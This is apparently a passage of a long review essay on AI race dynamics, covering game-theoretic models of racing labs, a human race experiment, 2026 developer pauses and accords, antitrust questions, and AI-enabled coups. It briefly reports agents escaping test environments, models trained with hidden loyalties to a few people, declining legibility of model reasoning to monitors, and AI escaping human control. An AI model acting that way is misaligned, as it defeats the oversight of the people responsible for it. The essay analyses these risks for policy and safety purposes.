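In Gan's model, each of two competing labs requires a 5% improvement in survival to accept a month's delay. The required improvement rises to 8.3% with three labs and 10.6% with four. An extra lab gives each of the others one more rival to take the prize from, and makes each lab's own systems a smaller part of the total danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a fixed pool of resources, but in Gan's model each lab brings its own computing power.

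That result depends partly on how Gan counts danger. In the main version, the industry is equally dangerous with two labs or five if they do the same share of research. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, labs may respond to more competition by doing less research. But total risk still rises from one lab to five in every case Gan calculates.

Gan's most surprising result is that, in the model, open source slows labs to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them to. If every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about capabilities, they all work from the same frontier. No lab can get ahead, so the race ends, and each lab is fully exposed to the danger its research adds to.

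Publishing a model's parameters falls far short of this. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by several months, developers keep most of their methods to themselves, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Gan recognises that each of these facts weakens the result. Gan's model also leaves out misuse, the main objection to open AI models with dangerous skills.

If only one of the three labs adopts the common rule's research share, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is about 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring. The lab that acted alone would also have a reason to break its promise, since it could gain by speeding up again.

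Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible promise by one firm will lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model with three labs, a small amount of restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times each lab's other business, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main case the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so it is very uncertain whether a real rival would slow down or speed up.

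Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab still gains as much from going faster. But it might make the race safer by increasing safety research. If every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, although labs would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4%.

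Gan presents the fall to 54% as modest, but it is slightly larger than the fall one lab achieves by almost halting its capability research. However, nothing in the Accord requires labs to devote five times as much computing power to safety. Labs that devoted 25% of their computing power to safety and 75% to capability research would also have none left for customers. This is possible in the model only because Gan leaves customers' payments out of what labs try to maximise. The same is true of the four or five racing labs that put 95% into capability research.

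### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in an AI race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If both players chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

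The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players split them if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

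Even with the 90% maximum, players have a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins with 110.4 points but has a 10% chance of losing them, so the average is about 99 points.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found practically no difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it didn't. They later added the 10% group, which behaved differently, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to a caption, people made more unsafe choices at the higher risks, while the signs of the statistical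 results indicate that they made fewer.

The clearest other pattern in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest analysis, the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last choice had been Unsafe. That would raise a 60% chance of switching to about 73%.

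The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out what players had done in the first round. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the effects of the rival's last choice and of race position both narrowly missed significance.

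The researchers found these patterns after their main predictions failed, so someone needs to repeat the experiment with the new predictions registered first. The patterns also don't prove that one player's unsafe choice caused the other's, because each choice depends on everything both players did earlier. The players risked only their own points, whereas a real developer may put everyone else at risk too. In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played the same game and followed more extreme policies than people did.

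### What the models leave out

In all of these races, safety slows a developer down or costs it money. But customers also pay for some kinds of safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety is often hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should lead firms to invest a good deal in preventing many types of accident. A business that uses an AI agent, for example, doesn't want it to delete records or attack a supplier. However, the article predicts that firms will neglect research on catastrophic risks, because that research does less to win customers in the short run.

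A developer that cuts corners may also get caught. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this possibility. Two teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe team loses all its customers for the round if somebody exposes it. Suppose that the unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast, so that it normally gets 60% of the market and the safe team gets 40%. If the chance of exposure is $p$, they earn the same, before the cost of precautions, when

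$$0.6(1 - p) = p + 0.4(1 - p)$$

This gives $p = 1/6$. If exposure is more likely than that, the safe team earns more. Outside testing and investigations could therefore make careful development more profitable, even without a limit on speed, if customers leave when they learn of a problem. Customers may stay if every developer has had similar incidents.

Real developers can also slow down after a bad test and speed up again when a rival gets close. Firms can do this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), but the labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it throughout takeoff. Developers also differ in ways that these models mostly leave out. One may have more chips, another may have better researchers, and a third may have a government that depends on it. A developer's leaders may care about more than profit, or may be wrong about how dangerous their systems are.

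None of the numbers in these models come from measuring how real developers respond to one another. A direct test would compare how long developers spend on safety checks when a rival is close behind and when none is. The available cases are mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a growing number of reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at a time when Anthropic had roughly caught up with the company in sales.

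## Whether competing developers can slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University, starts from these remarks and examines how far companies that care only about profit would go before they stopped voluntarily.

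In many models of AI races, a developer gains by rushing no matter what its rivals do. Hassabis and Amodei describe a different situation, in which a developer would rather stop if its rivals stop and continue if they continue. Its decision then depends on what it can see of its rivals and how it expects them to respond.

### Stopping when a rival is watching

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that develop AI at the same fixed speed until they stop for good. A firm earns more profit as its own AI improves and less as its rival's AI improves. Development also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. This risk depends on how advanced the leading AI is and disappears once both firms have stopped, though they keep earning money from the AI they have already built.

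Suppose another year of development always raises a firm's profit by 10%, and the yearly risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by two percentage points a year. After five years, the risk of losing everything reaches 10%, which equals the gain from continuing, so a firm whose rival had already stopped would stop too. If both firms are still developing at that point and one stops, the other sees it and stops at once. Stopping first therefore gives the rival no advantage, so neither firm continues past year five.

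This limit is far from safe, because by year five the firms have already taken a 22% chance of disaster. Close competition can also move the limit later. If firms split a market according to whose AI is better, a firm that improves its system wins customers from its rival and earns more from each one. If that raised the gain from 10% to 15% a year, the firms might go on for seven and a half years, and the chance of disaster would reach 43%. The firms also count only their own lost profits, although a disaster could do far more harm to everyone else.

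### Late news and doubtful rivals

A rival may take a while to notice that a firm has stopped. During that time, the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the news travels slowly enough, both firms may race forever. Let $\alpha$ be the yearly gain in profit from a firm's own progress, $\beta$ the yearly loss from its rival's progress, $\lambda$ the yearly danger and $r$ the rate at which firms discount future profits. When the danger is constant and greater than $\alpha$, racing forever can be stable if the average delay is longer than

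$$\frac{\lambda - \alpha + \beta}{r\alpha}$$

With a danger of 12%, a gain of 10%, a loss of 5% and a discount rate of 10%, that is seven years. A delay of a few months would therefore make two rational firms stop somewhat late, because each would like the other to stop first, but it would not keep them racing forever.

Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be irrational and never stop, whatever its rival does. With the same numbers and an average delay of six months, a firm that stops first can expect 9.25 times its current yearly profit in total if its rival is rational, but only 3.70 times if the rival never stops. Racing forever is worth 5.88 times its current profit. If $p$ is the chance that the rival is rational, stopping first is worthwhile when

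$$9.25p + 3.70(1-p) \ge 5.88$$

or when $p$ is at least 39%. Below that, both firms race until the disaster happens, even if both are in fact rational. If each firm is 80% sure of the other, the chance that two rational firms both race forever is at most about 3%. But the model has only two firms. If a developer had five rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of responding, the chance that all five would respond is only 33%.

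More transparency can make things worse. If firms plan to stop on the same day, each is tempted to keep going until it has checked that the other stopped, and faster news strengthens that temptation by shortening the wait. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, disaster would come within a year on average, and each firm gives the other only about an 8% chance of being rational. The firms can still stop together if news takes more than 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes attractive enough that they can again avoid a race to disaster.

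The model also assumes that danger ends when development ends. If existing AI remains dangerous, a firm that stops still faces that risk, so its decision depends on how fast the risk is growing. If the risk is high but no longer rising, the firm has no reason to stop.

### Keeping to the speed of safety research

*Racing to Ruin* leaves out temporary pauses, the kind developers have announced so far. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, lets two firms speed up or slow down at any time. Safety, which includes alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed fraction $g$ of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading AI is level with safety or behind it. Once the leading AI gets ahead, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and a pause removes the danger only when safety has caught up.

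The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing exactly as fast as safety does. If both race, each firm's profit grows by $\alpha - \beta$ a year. If both pace, it grows by only $g(\alpha - \beta)$, but without the danger. For a constant danger $\lambda$, pacing is at least as good for both firms when

$$\frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)} \ge \frac{1}{r + \lambda - (\alpha-\beta)}, \quad \text{or} \quad \lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

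Suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed, so that $g = 0.5$, and racing raises both firms' profits by 10% a year. The cutoff is then $0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.05$. Racing adds 5 percentage points to yearly growth, so it stops being worthwhile when the yearly danger of losing everything reaches 5%. If the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, which is the constant danger that would make racing equally valuable.

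One test of an agreement to slow down is whether both firms do better pacing together than racing together. A second is whether either firm would gain by breaking away while the other keeps pacing, and many agreements that would benefit everyone fail it. In this model, the two tests have the same cutoff as long as each firm immediately sees what the other has built, because a firm that breaks away doesn't get the lead it hoped for when its rival starts racing too.

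If a firm's own progress raises its profit by 15% a year and its rival's progress lowers that profit by 5%, there is a second cutoff, $(1-g)\alpha$, at a danger of 7.5%. When the danger is below 5%, the firms race. Between 5% and 7.5%, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At a danger of 6% and a discount rate of 15%, pacing is worth ten years of current profit and racing about nine, but a firm that slows down while its rival always races only loses its lead. Above 7.5%, racing is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.

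Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety advanced at 80% of top speed, the first cutoff would fall to 2%, because the firms would give up less growth by pacing. But a leader already far ahead of safety keeps racing, since waiting would take too long and be dangerous. An agreement to pace therefore has to start before any developer gets that far ahead.

The cutoff would probably be much higher for companies growing as fast as today's AI developers. If racing raised both firms' profits by 40% a year, the danger would have to reach 20% a year before pacing became the better choice. Few executives would put the danger that high, since most AI researchers put even the total chance of catastrophe lower. The model also works only if firms discount future profits faster than racing makes them grow, which is a strange assumption about companies that are investing so much for returns in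 the 2030s.

### Models that rivals can't see

Firms can break away in secret if they use models in-house before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it. A rival notices a new model only on its release, and until then the model brings neither profit nor danger. A firm that breaks away can build up a lead throughout the delay, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then starts racing. These are the longest delays at which pacing would hold, using the numbers above:

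| Yearly danger from racing | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing never holds |
| 5.1% | 5 months |
| 5.5% | 2.2 years |
| 6% | 4.9 years |
| 7.5% or more | Any delay |

If the danger is only just high enough to justify pacing, a delay of a few months can ruin the agreement. Hidden models matter much less when the danger is clearly higher. But with any delay at all, all developers racing remains a Nash equilibrium, however great the danger.

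Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator with access to a company's internal research could shorten the delay. This would work only if competitors learned what the evaluator found. An evaluator who reported only to the company or its regulator might improve safety without giving competitors any more reason to slow down.

### What developers stopped before November

A month after Davos, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires for more capable models. Under a new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy therefore no longer requires a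 pause in a close race, when a developer would lose the most by pausing.

By June Anthropic had also pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one of the rivals will never slow down. That may be right, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models each want to slow down only if the other does, so a conditional promise is closer to what they need. However, nobody had set up a way for the companies to check on one another.

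In July, more than 1,300 people signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing frontier AI, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The letter's title describes the signatories as 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. The letter did not stop any work or bind their employers.

The companies did stop some work of their own. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. These are the main stoppages before November:

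| When in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | Claude Mythos | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the riskier training |
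| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |

The August and September pauses followed incidents in which agents got out of their test environments. Except for Mythos, the pauses affected work inside the companies, and customers could keep using the models already on sale.

The companies have said little about what they gave up by doing this. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but it has not put a figure on it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects and moved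 the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

Outsiders could see that Mythos was not on general release, but not whether a training run had stopped. Most of the evidence that any did comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its competitors, and says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

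### The September essay and the White House Accord

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match that commitment. Hassabis and Musk also supported pacing, so four of the industry's best-known leaders now publicly favoured it.

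The essay didn't stop any work either. Anthropic later let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff, but METR found that the company was speeding up. Outside evaluators can show how fast a company is moving, but they don't slow it down unless rivals or regulators respond to what they find.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A court could not enforce the Accord. An auditor could check whether a company has the controls it promised, but not whether it is keeping to an agreed pace, because the Accord sets no limit on speed, as Gan points out.

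### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei published a second part to his essay and announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident caused the delay. Anthropic wants to improve its security and the model's alignment first, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

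Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for some of the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. The company has also fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make their parameters harder to steal.

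Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent rate of progress, six weeks adds about 1.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is less than the margin of error on a single model's score, so an outsider probably couldn't detect the delay from the finished model.

Tech Trenches similarly complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pre-training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed part of the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, where it said it had recently put off pre-training a new model "for more than a month" to protect it better against theft. This makes the delay more believable, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but it also means that Anthropic had decided on much of the delay before Amodei presented it as part of a wider plan to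 slow down.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day, according to WPXI. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay.

Anthropic has also adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, but Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research, and a lot of research improves both safety and capability. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days after a significantly more powerful model, and compares this to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. If each generation of models would otherwise take six months to help produce the next, a 75-day wait would lengthen the cycle to at most eight and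 a half months. The actual effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

The wait is part of Amodei's proposal for a federal law, which would also require:

- risk assessments before training a model and before using it inside the company, as well as before releasing it;
- compulsory tests by government agencies or by organisations that the government licenses;
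- independent evaluators inside companies, with much the same access as employees;
- limits on AI that improves itself without people;
- a ban on training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until safety and security have improved enough.

A regulator with these powers could stop a training run as well as a release. Amodei considered limiting how much computing power companies may use to improve capabilities, but preferred limiting the capabilities themselves. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether, because he thinks it would be impossible and that the benefits of AI are too great.

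In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz objects to the theory behind this plan. He writes that Amodei has to believe that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If alignment is much harder than that, a few extra weeks won't help much. Mowshowitz also questions Anthropic's "race to the top", in which it leads by example. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz likes this, but points out that a company could set the same example from second place, without adding to the race for the most capable AI.

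### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. These limits could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

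The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Researchers can now read much of the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Brockman said reading this reasoning may become less useful as models do more of their computation without writing it down, so a developer could reach the first threshold because its models had become harder to understand as well as more capable.

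To decide where the thresholds are, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the $N$ pieces of a text probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_N$ as it reads them in order, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct next piece of text a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower scores. But developers split text into pieces differently. Suppose two models give a passage exactly the same probability, but one splits it into 100 pieces and the other into 80. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second has a perplexity of about 5.7, even though it predicts the passage equally well. Developers would need to agree on the test passages and on a way to correct for differences in splitting.

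OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity scores over time even though they are commercially sensitive. The scores come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them yet. They could still help rivals notice a breakthrough sooner, if OpenAI publishes them before it releases the model.

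OpenAI's proposal did not include a new pause or a date for one. Diario TI also notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wants shared standards so that more cautious labs don't fall behind. That is a good reason for a common rule, but a rule without checks would leave those labs in the same position as before. Amodei would have the law set the rule, while Altman and Brockman rely on developers to agree on it.

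### Whether pacing would be a cartel

When competitors agree to hold back a better product, economists usually call it a cartel. Each of Fudenberg and Koh's firms keeps to its pace because the other would retaliate if it didn't, much as cartel members keep prices high. Both firms make more money by pacing. The model leaves out customers, who would lose something in practice. If AI prices fell at half their recent speed, a given level of performance would become only about 2.2 to 3.2 times cheaper each year, instead of 5 to 10 times.

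Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. Arguing that competition is dangerous may not be a valid defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

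Developers can slow down legally in other ways. A company can decide by itself to delay a model, as Anthropic says it did, and watching how its rivals respond does not turn that decision into an agreement. Companies can generally lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and following such a law is not a conspiracy. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, and companies that keep to one have a defence against antitrust claims. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that defence for a slowdown in AI.

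Antitrust law also makes it harder for developers to watch one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing works best when rivals know about each other's unreleased systems, but competitors who exchange such details privately can appear to be colluding. An independent evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing only whether each company had stayed below a threshold. A capability limit would also leave developers free to compete on price and on products that use models below the limit.

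### Who would gain from a slowdown

A related objection is that a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said about the risks. Even if they did, the rules they proposed could still suit their company.

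UA.News reports that critics had further objections in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. One of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state rules. Amodei's November essay says that states should be free to set stricter standards. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of capture for another reason. He argues that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are mostly wary of the industry.

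How much a slowdown protects the leader depends on how it is designed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, so the leader gives up its lead. A limit on the most capable models would have a similar effect, since followers could develop freely until they reached it. Slowing every developer by the same proportion would be better for the leader, because at half speed a rival three months behind would need six months to cover the same distance. Expensive tests and audits would also favour large companies unless they were required only for models near the limit.

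Amodei's main reason for not going further is China. He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up 12 to 23% of such a lead if Chinese developers carried on at the same speed. But they might slow down too, because they gain so much from following American developers, so a short American slowdown may reduce the lead by less than that. A long one would probably need an agreement between the two governments.

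The objection that nobody could enforce a promise to slow down is strongest against voluntary pauses. Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause when it became inconvenient, and it alone decides when its current delay ends. In Gan's model, restraint by a single lab lowers the risk, but the lab is tempted to speed up again, as a real developer with large bills would be. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can keep to a pace without a court to enforce it if they see the danger to their own profits as high enough and notice quickly when a rival speeds up. Otherwise, a law would have to enforce the pace, and inspectors would need to find hidden training runs before the developers finished them.

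## One project or several: who would control the transition

A government that can't get competing developers to slow down together could merge them into one project. In most models of AI races, fewer competitors mean less pressure to cut corners on safety. But those models mainly cover accidents and leave out what the people in charge of the only project might do with it.

### Merging the Western projects

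Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* in 2024. The paper examines whether to centralise the West's AGI projects by merging them or closing all but the leading one. "Western" here mostly means American.

Merging would end the race between American companies, but Forethought thinks the benefit might be small. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition also does some good, because rivals look for flaws in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem responsible.

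Merging the American projects into one could widen or narrow the US lead over China. Pooling computing power might speed up the work, and the project could later use its bigger lead to proceed more cautiously. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan, where a large share of the world's advanced chips are made. A single project would also probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if the government had set it up to beat China, pausing at the crucial moment might be politically harder, however large the lead.

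One project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and the government could help protect it. But it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. Some weak points increase with the number of staff and buildings, so a very large project could be harder to protect than several small ones. Forethought expects that centralising would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which would have both the means and a stronger motive to steal the models.

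Forethought's deciding argument is about power. Competing projects have the expertise to notice each other's wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell good systems to keep their customers, which gives everyone else access to advanced AI. A single project would face neither pressure, and would probably work more closely with the government. Its founders could write rules to compensate, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or banning it from political lobbying. But such rules would be a weaker safeguard than a company's need to sell its models to survive, because a powerful project could drop them.

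Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. It thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. In a good version of one project, for instance, the project would only pre-train and safety-test models, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. In a good version of several projects, a central body would have to approve the training of any significantly more capable model.

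### More projects, more chances of failure

The main reply is that if a single badly designed superintelligence could do irreversible damage, every independent project is another chance of building one. If each of $n$ projects has an independent chance $q$ of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 5\%$, that is 5% for one project and 23% for five. Suppose that merging the five adds a chance $r$ that the leaders of the merged project seize power, and that this can't happen with five. Merging then lowers the total danger only if

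$$r < 1 - (1-q)^4$$

The limit is 18.5% if $q$ is 5%, but only 3.9% if $q$ is 1%. People who think AI is likely to escape human control should therefore accept a much greater risk from concentrated power. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and says a much higher estimate could change its conclusion.

The formula probably makes several projects look too dangerous. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw in one project's system may well be in the others' too. If all five would succeed or fail together, they are no riskier than one. The formula also assumes that nobody could contain a dangerous system once it existed. Other developers' AI might help contain one, but only if defence is not much harder than attack, and nobody knows whether that will be true of superintelligence. On the other hand, having several projects makes theft easier, because a thief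 who wants a frontier model needs to break into only the worst-protected one.

A merger would probably change $q$ too. The project could take more care with each model because it would have no rivals at home, or less care because nobody outside would know enough to criticise it.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

Two projects could become one without government involvement if one developer agreed to help the other. OpenAI's Charter commits OpenAI to doing this if a safety-conscious project with compatible values gets close to AGI first. The typical condition is that the other project is more likely than not to succeed within two years, and the two developers would settle the details case by case.

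There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the promise. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and, according to Reuters, approached Amodei about replacing him and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined. The board was looking for a new chief executive, not helping a project that had got ahead.

If Lifland and colleagues' forecasts are roughly right, that condition may soon be met. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether another developer shared its values, how likely that developer was to succeed and whether OpenAI was behind. With Anthropic and OpenAI so close together, each could plausibly claim that it deserved the help. Keeping the promise would also mean giving up a very large business, which OpenAI didn't have when it wrote the Charter. If OpenAI did keep it, two of the leading projects would become one, concentrating power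 in the way that worries Forethought.

### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people who controlled advanced AI could take over a country. In the past, anyone seizing power needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers could refuse to fire, officials could ignore orders, and any of them could warn the public. AI systems that did these people's jobs would remove that protection.

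A smaller plot would also be easier to keep secret. If each person involved has a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot of 500 people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while a plot of ten has about a 90% chance.

Davidson and his co-authors identify three main dangers:

- **Open loyalty to one person.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
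- **Hidden loyalty.** An executive or a few engineers could secretly train a model to serve them. If that model helped to build later models, including military ones, it could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group could be the only people able to use AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Having several developers helps most with exclusive access, because a group gains less from a system if others have one nearly as good. It helps somewhat with hidden loyalties, since experts at other developers would know how to look for them. It does little to stop a president who demands obedient military AI, unless every capable developer refuses to supply it.

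The safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups* include training AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power, having independent experts search models for hidden loyalties, and dividing control of military AI among several people. These safeguards partly conflict with the hope that general AI will simply do what people specify. Amodei's drone army is dangerous because it never refuses orders. But an AI system that sometimes refuses its legal commander must judge when an order is unlawful, and if it judges badly, people may find it harder to correct.

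### The case for racing China

Many people in Washington worry more about a Chinese project reaching AGI first than about who controls an American one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) breaks the case for racing into four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and another country is racing or will.

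Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read series of essays in June 2024 that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

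Supporters of racing also argue that slowing down would delay safety work, because researchers may learn more about aligning powerful AI by studying it, and such systems could do some of the research themselves. Aschenbrenner thought that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for extra safety work at the most dangerous stage, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

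Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this plan takes a lot for granted. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. It would then have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to disarm it with bearable losses. The US government would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety. And although an American monopoly on superintelligence could keep out a foreign dictator, it could just as easily help a domestic one.

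### What drives RAND's model

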